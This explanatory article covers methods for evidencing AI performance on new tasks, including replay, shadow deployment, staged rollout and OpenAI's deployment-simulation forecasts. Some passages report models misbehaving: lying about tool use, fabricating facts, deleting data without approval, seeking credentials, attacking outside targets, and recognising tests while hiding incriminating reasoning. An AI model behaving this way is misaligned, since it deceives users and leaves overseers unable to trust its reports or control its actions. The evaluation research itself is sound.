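# Gathering performance evidence for AI systems on new kinds of task

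## What counts as evidence when a task is new

An organisation that hands work to an AI system needs some reason to believe the system will do it well. For familiar work, the evidence is usually a record of similar cases. The system has handled many of them, someone has checked the results, and the organisation knows how often they were wrong. New work has no such record, so someone has to produce the evidence before or during the handover. Software engineers and medical researchers have been doing this the longest, and most of the methods come from them.

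Suppose a lender starts lending for the first time to sole traders, people who run a business in their own name without forming a company. Each month it receives 1,000 applications, and staff called underwriters grant or refuse each one. The lender would like an AI system to take over these decisions. The lender sees whether applicants repay only if it grants them loans, so it never learns whether those it refused would have repaid.

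### Terms, and three ways of having no data

Deciding on these applications is a task type, meaning a class of cases that call for the same kind of work and can be judged by the same standard. Drawing the boundary between task types takes some judgement. The lender may hold thousands of files on salaried borrowers. The standard for those cases is the same, whether the borrower repaid, but the work differs because a salaried applicant has payslips, while a sole trader has tax returns and a fluctuating bank balance. The old files are therefore evidence about a similar task type, and nobody yet knows how similar it is.

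A track record is a system's scored results on real cases of one task type. It belongs to the version of the system that produced those results. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents that modify themselves, proposes that operators treat each version that emerges during a live trial as a new candidate, unless a separately justified protocol covers the learning. The incumbent is the person, team or older system that now does the task and whose decisions take effect, such as the underwriters who decide on loans. Scoring needs a ground truth, the best available answer to whether an output was right. For a granted loan, the ground truth is whether the borrower repays. For many tasks, it is an expert's opinion, which is less reliable.

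People say that a task "has no data" in two different situations. Sometimes nobody has done it, as with the lender on the first morning, which can only wait for cases. Sometimes people have done the task but recorded only the outcome, or nothing at all. For example, an underwriter may phone an applicant, learn that his biggest customer always pays late in spring, grant the loan anyway, and write down only "granted". *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which concerns AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, recommends running an agent beside the existing process before it acts, partly because this reveals missing data and the corrections that employees make unseen.

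Sometimes a task has a long record, but only of people doing it. Physicians have long renewed prescriptions, but when the company Doctronic asked Utah for permission to let its AI system do so, that record contained nothing about the system. The company's proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), reported that in 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters, the system's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's 99.2% of the time. But choosing a treatment for an urgent complaint is a different type of task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug. In the first five months of actual renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations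 to renew. The sample was small, the company's own physicians did the reviewing, and the two percentages measure different kinds of agreement, so the difference doesn't show a fall in quality. Still, the 99% figure would have been a poor basis for staffing the pilot.

### Why a benchmark score does not fill the gap

AI developers usually have a number to offer at this point, the system's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases with known answers. The score is an average. Let f(xᵢ) be the system's answer to case xᵢ, let yᵢ be the right answer, and let ℓ measure how bad a mismatch is. The error over n cases is then

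(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The lender wants to know the expected value of ℓ on applications that have yet to arrive. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which brings ideas from psychological and educational testing to machine learning, treats the step from measured error to expected error as an inference that needs supporting assumptions. The usual assumption is that the test cases are a random sample from the same population as the future cases, but no benchmark's cases were drawn from the sole traders who will apply next month.

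A larger benchmark does not solve this problem. *MetaRoute-Bench* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) compared rules that an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in several steps, often with software tools) might use to choose between actions such as answering directly, calling a tool or running code. The experiment produced 43,200 runs, in which the best rule succeeded 79.4% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a strong fixed rule. But the tasks were synthetic, a simulator determined which runs succeeded, and the paper itself does not present the result as evidence of effectiveness in production.

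The setting differs as well as the cases. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites 2018 work on pneumonia detection in which performance varied between hospitals and the models could apparently exploit hospital-specific information. For an agent, the setting includes its tools and budget. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that a benchmark score measured under one token limit (a cap on how much text the agent may use) may not carry over to a deployment with a different limit.

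A benchmark answer has no consequences, such as an applicant complaining, sending a missing document or defaulting. An agent may also score well by behaving in ways that would be unacceptable outside the benchmark. *Log analysis* mentions agents that bypass security policies or ignore a requirement to ask the user for confirmation.

Strong test results do not guarantee good performance in real use. Independent evaluations found that the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed hospital tool, performed substantially worse in real use than expected (Qi, Li and colleagues, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. One reason is that testers substitute a convenient metric for what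 they care about without showing that the two are correlated, which *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) calls proxy displacement. For example, a high score on questions about credit rules does not by itself show that a system will approve loans that people repay.

Benchmarks are still useful for ruling systems out. A model that cannot read a clean bank statement in a test is unlikely to cope with a crumpled one from a sole trader. A good score justifies a trial on real cases, although, as *Log analysis* observes, deployers naturally take it as a sign that the system is ready for use.

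### From replay to full use

The trial normally proceeds in steps, each giving the system more contact with the real task. Lists of these steps vary. Qi and colleagues recommend seven stages for agents, ending with runs on real inputs without side effects, gradual release and monitoring in production. A five-step sequence suits both loan decisions and software: replay, shadow deployment, human-approved action, staged rollout and full use.

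Replay means giving the new system stored inputs and recording its answers. It lets the lender see how the system answers large numbers of real applications without risk to anyone, but not how an applicant would have responded to a different decision. It also requires stored applications, which the lender won't have until the underwriters have worked through some months of them.

In shadow deployment, the system runs on live inputs, but its outputs go into a log and have no effect. The lender can now observe how the system copes with today's applications, including incomplete and badly scanned ones, but not what its decisions would have led to. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) measured what live inputs add by testing upgrades to software components first in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and then in shadow. Its case study was embodied agents, which are AI systems that control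 a body such as a robot. The sandbox caught 60% of the detected faults, and shadow running caught the other 40%. Instability in the way a component retried failed actions appeared only under live timing. Another test bed would give a different split, and neither percentage includes faults that escaped both stages.

With human-approved action, the system proposes an action and a person approves or overrules it before it takes effect. This shows how often a competent person approves the system's proposals and what happens after they do. It does not show what would have happened if the overruled proposals had gone ahead, or how the system would perform without human review. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises organisations to define which decisions a human must review before execution, which afterwards, and which the agent may take alone.

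A staged rollout lets the system act on a growing share or range of real cases, with a test before each increase. In software the first stage is often a canary release, which sends a small share of live traffic to the new version. For the first time, the lender observes the consequences of decisions the system made by itself. The lender gets no direct evidence about kinds of case it has not yet included, and it will probably miss harms that are rare or slow to appear.

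In full use, the system handles every case. The lender then gets more results than at any earlier stage, and they cover the whole range of cases, including unusual ones. But it no longer sees what the underwriters would have decided, so it cannot compare the system with them.

Utah's pilots show the later steps in an actual agreement. For Doctronic's first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards, and from then on they check 5–10% of renewals each month. A second company, Legion, renews psychiatric medications under a similar scheme with pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Nolla Health, whose system writes first-time prescriptions for acne creams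 and gels, has shorter review stages. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) lists them as 100 patients with review before release, 400 with review afterwards, and then monthly checks of at least 10%.

Not every project needs every step, and a project may have to return to an earlier one. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* suggests that a canary release may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents, whereas an agent that can change records may need shadow running or human approval first. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that investigate and repair faults in online services, proposes returning a system to shadow mode if its unsupported actions increase or if the coverage of the monitoring data it receives changes. The operators would then have to gather the replay and canary evidence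 again.

### The outcome that happened and the outcome that would have

Replay and shadow deployment don't show what would have happened if the system's decision had taken effect, and human approval shows it only partly. For any application, let Y(d) be the outcome if decision d takes effect, with a the underwriter's decision and b the system's. The lender's files contain Y(a), but the lender needs Y(b) to judge the system.

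If the underwriter and the system would both grant the loan on the same terms, Y(a) and Y(b) are the same, and the repayment record can be used to score both. If the underwriter grants the loan and the system would have refused, the lender can still work out the result of refusing, because it knows whether the borrower paid. If the underwriter refuses and the system would have granted the loan, Y(b) is missing, and better record-keeping would not help, because there was no loan to repay. If both refuse, the outcomes are again the same, but nobody learns whether refusing was wise. Outcomes that are recorded only when someone makes a certain decision are called selective labels.

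Many tasks don't have this problem. When a system reads the total off an invoice, the right total is on the paper whatever anyone does with the answer, so the incumbent and the system can be checked against the same ground truth. The problem arises when the decision changes what happens next or what anyone can observe, as with a loan, a treatment, or a reply to a customer whose next message depends on it.

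Where Y(b) cannot be obtained, organisations often measure agreement with the incumbent instead, as the Utah pilots do in their first phase. But a system that reproduced every mistake of the underwriters would agree with them perfectly, and any improvement on their decisions would count as disagreement. In Doctronic's urgent-care figures, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and where the two differed, expert reviewers judged the system's performance superior 36.1% of the time. These figures are the company's own, but they illustrate why a disagreement cannot automatically count as an error by the system.

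The dispute over the pilot involves the same gap. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, warning that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) responded by pointing to the first phase, in which a licensed physician reviews every refill. That review can catch a refill that looks wrong at the time, but it is much less likely to catch the harm the board described, which would emerge long after the physician and the system had agreed on the refill. In an undated update to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. It also reported no robust evidence of benefit, since most of the outcome measures belong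 to later phases.

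## Replaying earlier conversations with a new model

Replay needs only stored inputs and the new system, so a developer can do it before anyone outside the company has used it. In June 2026, OpenAI published a detailed test of the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used stored ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in public use, then compared the forecasts with what happened. Misbehaviour here covers content that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as harassment, and deceptive conduct, such as inventing the result of a web search.

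Developers usually test for such behaviour with prompts written or chosen to be difficult. These prompts show what a model does in hard cases, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe answer 21% of the time on OpenAI's difficult prompts about harassment, but the rate in real traffic was about 0.063% of answers.

The lender's problem of missing outcomes mostly doesn't arise here. A grader can read the model's answer and reasoning and tell whether it made up a search result, without knowing what the user would have typed next.

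### The five steps

Y is the model now in use, and X is the candidate. The researchers first draw user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. For each message, they delete everything that came after it and call what remains the prefix. Every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so a given request for a recipe is as likely to enter the sample as a given request for help with a crime.

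Next, X writes one new answer to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product. The earlier answers still come from Y, and nobody simulates the user's reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

In the third step, an automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the developer's list. The researchers add what it finds to the list, then freeze a grader for each category. Each grader is a language model with fixed instructions for labelling answers. The share of replayed answers that the grader for category c flags, written r_c(X → Y), is the forecast for r_c(X), the share it will flag once X is in real use.

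In the last step, after release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic from X and check whether they missed an important category, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were. Because the graders are the same, a close match shows that replay reproduced the graders' results on real traffic, even if the graders are sometimes wrong.

### How good the forecasts were

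The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the other three. All came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The results don't cover business customers, OpenAI's own employees, software that calls the models directly, or conversations with file attachments, because the researchers left these out.

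The researchers forecast rates in 20 categories for GPT-5.4. They registered a set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and looked at the outcomes for the first time the next day. The main analysis uses the April forecasts, which the researchers made after the release but before seeing the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

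Williams and colleagues compared replay with two alternatives. One was a set of challenging prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already used this set in launch decisions. The other alternative was to assume that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one.

Replay did best at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across the three model changes, the real rate rose or fell by at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases, counting only the categories of forbidden content that the challenging prompts cover. Replay got the direction right in 12 of these and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on the prompts, so they could not show a change. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecasts.

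The advantage shrinks to 20 against 16 out of 27 when small changes are included. Developers learn which changes were large only after release, so they can't tell beforehand whether a predicted increase belongs to the group in which replay was nearly always right.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across the releases was 1.5-fold, so that a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically appear as about 15 or 7. But for GPT-5.4, assuming no change did about as well. The registered test scored each forecast p by

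−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where K is the number of flagged answers among N, and a lower score is better. Replay scored better than the no-change assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). A few common behaviours largely determined that average, and replay did very well on some of them and very badly on others. The rates below are per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
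|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which the no-change assumption missed. But it also predicted a sharp fall in fabricated facts, whereas the real rate rose. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. Replay's estimate was 21 times too low, while last period's rate would have been about three times too low. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

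When a rate hardly changes, a guess of no change is hard to beat, and replay only adds its own error. Replay came closer to the actual rate than the no-change guess in three of the nine categories that changed by less than 1.5-fold, and in eight of the other eleven. The comparison with rate estimates from the challenging prompts favoured replay in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the outcomes. The correction made replay look worse.

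The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has been tested on only one real case. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later audited a simulated GPT-5.1 release and found that the audit would have caught it. The behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the test.

### Unfaithful surroundings and a shifted mix of inputs

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because users of the new model send different messages from users of the old one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from its own traffic. In their notation this gives the rate r(X → X), which they could compare with both the forecast and the real rate. On a logarithmic scale the total error is then a sum:

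log [r(X → Y) / r(X)] = log [r(X → Y) / r(X → X)] + log [r(X → X) / r(X)].

The first term on the right measures the shift in inputs, since the model and the environment are the same and only the prefixes differ. In the second term, the prefixes come from the same traffic but the environment differs. The terms can have opposite signs and partly cancel, so a forecast may be close to the true value even though it contains both errors.

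The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate answers differed from the software that serves real users, a problem they have since corrected. This is fairly good news for the method, because a developer can repair its own software but has little control over what people ask. However, the result covers only one small step, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, within the same product.

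More recent prefixes may reduce the other part of the error. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. The study drew its prefixes from a long period, and Williams and colleagues now think the most recent traffic might have worked better. They add that OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so users did not cause all of the variation.

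Before release, a developer can measure how much of the error comes from the environment by replaying the old model on its own traffic and comparing the results with the records of what it did. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, and found a median error of 1.5-fold. Some of the differences were too large to be noise. For its forecasts, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that distortions affecting both equally would cancel out. This may be why replay is better at predicting whether a rate will rise or fall than at predicting the rate itself.

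OpenAI has found it difficult to keep up the final check, which compares forecasts with real rates. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, gave forecasts from replay, including a harassment rate of about 0.056% of conversation turns, and warned that the estimates sometimes had significant biases. By the time of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. Keeping a copy of the old simulation until the check is complete would avoid this problem.

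### Simulating an agent's tools

A chat answer depends mostly on the text that precedes it, but an agent's next step may depend on hundreds of earlier tool calls, the state of a set of files, and whether a network service was down. Recreating all of these conditions is often impossible, and running an unreleased model on the live systems would risk causing the damage that the test is meant to predict.

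Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes what the tool would have returned. They tested it on about 120,000 trajectories, which are records of an agent's successive steps, from OpenAI employees' use of the coding agent Codex. The simulator could consult four aids:

- the original trajectory, so that an identical command receives the identical result, including any service failure;
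- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no network;
- a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers gave a third model the shared beginning of a trajectory with a real and a simulated ending, and asked this judge to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, where random guessing would give 50%. The researchers had tuned the simulator's instructions over eight rounds while also trying to strengthen the judge.

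A simulated result can look real to a judge and still differ from what the tool would have returned. Stronger evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding traffic, where it misbehaved at rates that OpenAI describes as just about within error bars of the real ones. The realism score was lower in later tests, at 42% in those of GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% in those of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. But those tests used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge instead of a GPT-5.4 model, and a better judge would lower the score even if the simulator had not changed.

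OpenAI has some evidence that the agent forecasts correctly predict the direction of change. Replay indicated that, compared with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Monitoring of real use inside the company showed increases of similar size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which an automated monitor flagged such actions 34 times for Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but flagged Astra more often for searching out login credentials.

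### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

A forecast is unreliable if the model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of tests of their behaviour. Replay might reduce this problem because its prompts come from real people.

Williams and colleagues examined this with GPT-5.2. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was real traffic or a test. They also had a monitor read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers and count how often the model considered how it was being overseen. OpenAI calls this metagaming.

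| Source of the conversations | Classed as a test | Metagaming in the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Ordinary evaluations | 98.9–100% | 0.84–76% |

The ordinary evaluations included mathematics questions, coding tasks and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. The detector seems to have relied on obvious features such as exam-style wording or a request for a file named solution.py. The real traffic it misclassified often came from users testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. So replayed chats were about as hard to recognise as real ones, at least for GPT-5.2.

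The gap is wider for agents. In the coding replay, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of trajectories, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so the 0.76% is an imperfect baseline, and OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% more informative. OpenAI also found that metagaming was almost equally common in real and replayed traffic. When it removed every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% in the full set.

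Removing those tasks accounts only for awareness that the model wrote down. The same system card reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The 57% figure therefore makes recognition a less likely explanation for the improvement but doesn't rule it out.

Outside testers have had the same difficulty with scenarios they built themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in which language models simulated every tool. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation. The institute does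 not yet know how far this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacked only targets it correctly believed were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would act against real systems. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Partly for that reason, Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence either way.

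### Tasks with no traffic to replay

All of these forecasts start from records of an earlier model in the same product. A developer without such records has to use inputs from elsewhere, and Williams and colleagues measured how much less accurate the forecasts then become. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors received free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for sharing their chats. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat replay correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

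That is a modest loss of accuracy, but WildChat is a close substitute because it records people chatting with an earlier version of the same product. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that estimates from WildChat had errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or promising to continue a task in the background, than in the rest. A few near-zero estimates can inflate such a ratio, but these categories also did significantly worse on a measure that allows for sampling noise. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, so few resembled long work with tools.

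A poor substitute may still be good enough for choosing between models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and a GPT-5.4 judge looked for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that generates artificial test conversations aimed at serious misconduct. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may be detecting ordinary faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty, in which case the agreement is little evidence about dangerous behaviour. The judge was also an OpenAI model assessing competitors' models, although replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed the ranking.

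The lender's nearest equivalent of WildChat is its files on salaried borrowers, but replaying them would reveal very little about how the system interprets a sole trader's tax return. The right inputs are sole traders' applications, once enough have accumulated. These don't have to come from an earlier AI system, because an applicant fills in the form before anyone assesses it. A ChatGPT user's later messages, by contrast, respond to what the old model said. If the underwriters ask for further documents, though, the later part of the file depends on those requests.

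Recorded conversations can go out of date when a new model can do things the old one could not. Williams and colleagues warn that their results cover small steps between similar models and don't show that the method would work after a sudden change in capabilities, which would lead people to use the model differently. OpenAI also does not expect replay, at the scale of its experiments, to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Developers can partly compensate for this by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but that doesn't help if no old conversation would provoke the new failure.

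*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published about five weeks after the study, describes a model trained for long-running tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used those failures to build new evaluations before letting a limited group of staff use the model again.

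## Running a system in parallel without letting it act

Replay depends on old cases, and the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts came from differences between the simulated environment and the real product. Shadow deployment removes most of those differences because the candidate system receives each case as it arrives.

When a request comes in, the software sends it to both the current version and the new one. The user gets the current version's answer. The software stores both answers, with the time and cost of each, and compares them. *Scientist* (2016), from the code-hosting site GitHub, presents a tool that does most of this for programmers who are replacing old code. GitHub recommends fixing whatever causes the differences and measuring again until none remain.

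The lender would give each new application to the system as well as to an underwriter, and the applicant would hear only from the underwriter. The lender would also have to decide when the system should answer. If it answers on the first day and the underwriter decides a week later with two more bank statements, their decisions rest on different information. If it answers too late, the file it reads may already contain the underwriter's decision.

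### Dark launches, mirroring and challengers

An early version of the method was meant to catch mistakes by the people who maintain websites. In *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services*, Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues (2004) observed 42 such mistakes in experiments with an online auction service. They then built a walled-off part of the live system where an operator could test a changed server before users depended on it. The server received copies of real requests, live or from a log, and the software compared its replies with those of an equivalent server in normal use. The researchers found that this would have caught 28 of the 42 mistakes.

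Facebook (2008) called a test of its chat service a "dark launch". Ordinary Facebook pages connected to the new chat servers, requested the list of friends who were online and simulated sending messages, but showed the user nothing. According to the engineers' slides, which ProcessOne (2025) put online, the test began in February 2008 and chat was released to all 70 million users on 23 April. Facebook had no older chat service whose answers it could compare with the new one's, so the dark launch tested only whether the servers could carry the load.

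The term now covers comparisons too. *Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode* (2019), a practitioner's guide, uses "dark launch" and "shadow mode" as names for the same technique. It also describes traffic mirroring, in which the software that directs requests to servers copies the requests, so developers don't have to build the copying into the application.

Lenders often call the model in use the champion and its possible replacement the challenger. The challenger may score every application without affecting any decisions, which is shadow deployment, or it may decide a small share of applications, which is an experiment on real applicants. A report that a challenger "won" could refer to either, so it helps to ask which took place.

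### What GitHub found when it replaced its merge code

GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things* describes a parallel run from late 2015 in unusual detail. GitHub wanted to replace the slow script that performed merges with a faster program based on libgit2, a code library. A merge combines two sets of changes to the same files, or reports a conflict if they are incompatible. Mistakes could have damaged users' work.

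The engineers first ran both versions on 1% of merges. Their tool caught any crash in the new code before it could affect a user. It also ran the two versions in random order, because a fixed order can hide bugs or slowness. Most of the early mismatches occurred when the old code ran out of time on a merge that the new code completed. The rest occurred because the two versions put slightly different timestamps on their results.

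The engineers then increased the share of merges that ran through both versions. Each morning for four days, they reviewed the mismatches and slow runs from the night before and fixed the problems they found. Finally, they ran both versions on every merge for 24 hours and found no mismatches or slow cases. By then the tool had compared tens of millions of merges.

GitHub describes three mismatches from those four days in detail, and in two of them the old code was wrong. One of those two involved a file with exactly 768 conflicts. The old code reported the number of conflicts through a channel that counts from 0 to 255 and then restarts at 0. Because 768 is three times 256, the count came out as 0, and the old code treated a broken file as a successful merge. In the third mismatch, the new code lacked a step and reported thousands of conflicts in a simple merge. The run also revealed three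 serious speed problems in the new code, which in some cases took more than eight seconds to report a conflict that the old code reported in three milliseconds.

The engineers could tell which version was wrong by inspecting the merge itself. The lender's disagreements are harder to settle.

Aiming for no mismatches makes sense when the new version is supposed to do exactly what the old one did, but even then it can preserve old behaviour for too long. GitHub (2023) later replaced the libgit2 code with a newer program, Git's *merge-ort*, again comparing the two. According to a developer's note on a *merge-ort* bug fix, GitHub had used a "temporary" setting to make *merge-ort* match libgit2, and the setting stayed in place years longer than intended. It also happened to prevent the bug from appearing, so nobody at GitHub had noticed it.

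### What the log can and cannot show

A parallel run is especially good at revealing faults in how data reaches the system. A model may work well on a prepared table of applicants but badly in the product because the live software fills in a column differently. *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a system for detecting unusual ship movements, includes a drill in which the developers planted such a bug and constructed the stored data so that the candidate model would pass. The candidate had an AUROC of 1 on the stored data, meaning that it ranked every positive case above every negative one. In the shadow comparison, its outputs were off by 0.61 on average, against a limit of 0.05. The drill shows that a shadow step can catch this kind of fault, but not how common the fault is.

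The log also shows which fields are missing in practice, how long answers take, how often the system crashes, and how often it disagrees with the incumbent. To count disagreements, someone has to define when two answers are the same. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) describes a shadow run with eight users of Trio, a system that doses insulin automatically. From March to December 2025, an old and a new version of the dosing algorithm ran on identical inputs, and the new one did not affect any dose. The researchers ignored differences below set thresholds. For larger differences, they saved the full inputs and later replayed them through intermediate versions that contained only some of the bug fixes, which let them trace a difference to a particular fix.

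A language model can answer the same case differently when run twice, and underwriters also disagree with one another. If two underwriters would disagree on 8% of files, a system that disagrees with one of them on 10% is hardly unusual. The lender needs to give some files to a second underwriter and run the system twice on others before it can interpret the system's disagreement rate.

A log with no alarms can also be misleading. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports the shadow run of a checker that looks for made-up content in the output of an AI agent system. On its first day, the checker raised a false alarm about star ratings, which about ten sources repeat for legitimate reasons. In active use, it would have raised that alarm every day. The developers corrected the rule, and the checker raised no alarms in the next 26 days. This is good evidence that it rarely raises false alarms,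 but a checker that could not detect anything would also have raised none.

A parallel run can't show how people respond to the candidate's answers, because nobody receives them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow deployment for high-risk uses of language models and lists impact on workflow among the things it can assess. The claim about workflow seems too strong. The lender can find out whether the system produces an answer before the underwriter needs it, but not whether underwriters would read the answer, trust it too much or spend longer checking it than they now spend on the file.

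A parallel run also leaves out the effects of the system's own decisions. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) describes software that chooses which outside company should handle a request. In shadow mode, the software recorded which company it would have chosen while requests went by the old route. The team could check that it avoided companies with known faults at the time, but they could not observe whether a request would have succeeded at the company it preferred. The paper does not present these records as a complete experiment.

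An A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, has the opposite strengths. When Netflix moved its mobile app to a new way of fetching data, engineers saw signs in an A/B test that the new system's answers were less correct than the old one's. They struggled to identify the exact errors from such coarse measures, and they used replay testing for the next phase.

### When an agent leaves the incumbent's path

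So far, each request has produced one answer, but an agent takes several steps, and each depends on the results of earlier ones. Suppose an underwriter begins by asking the applicant for another bank statement, whereas the agent would begin by looking up a tax record. The agent needs the contents of that record to take its second step, but they aren't in the underwriter's log because nobody looked them up.

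The two paths are likely to separate early. If each of the agent's steps matches the incumbent's with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that they are still on the same path after k steps is

pᵏ.

*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compared two agents with human demonstrations of website tasks and found that 82% of the first agent's steps and 58% of the second's matched the human steps. The human demonstrations averaged about eight steps. If steps matched independently, the chance of staying on the human path for all eight would be 20% for the first agent and about 1% for the second. These figures are rough because real steps are not independent, but the agents averaged about 15 and 20 steps, so they did not just follow the human route.

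Short tasks reduce the problem without removing it. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that 68% of the deployed agents they studied take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. With an 82% match at each step, the chance of matching at all ten steps is still only about 14%.

**Predicting the next step.** The easiest remedy is to put the agent back on the incumbent's path after every step. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) uses this method for agents that operate phone apps. At each step, the model receives the history of the recorded path and proposes an action. The researchers' software compares this action with the recorded one but never carries it out.

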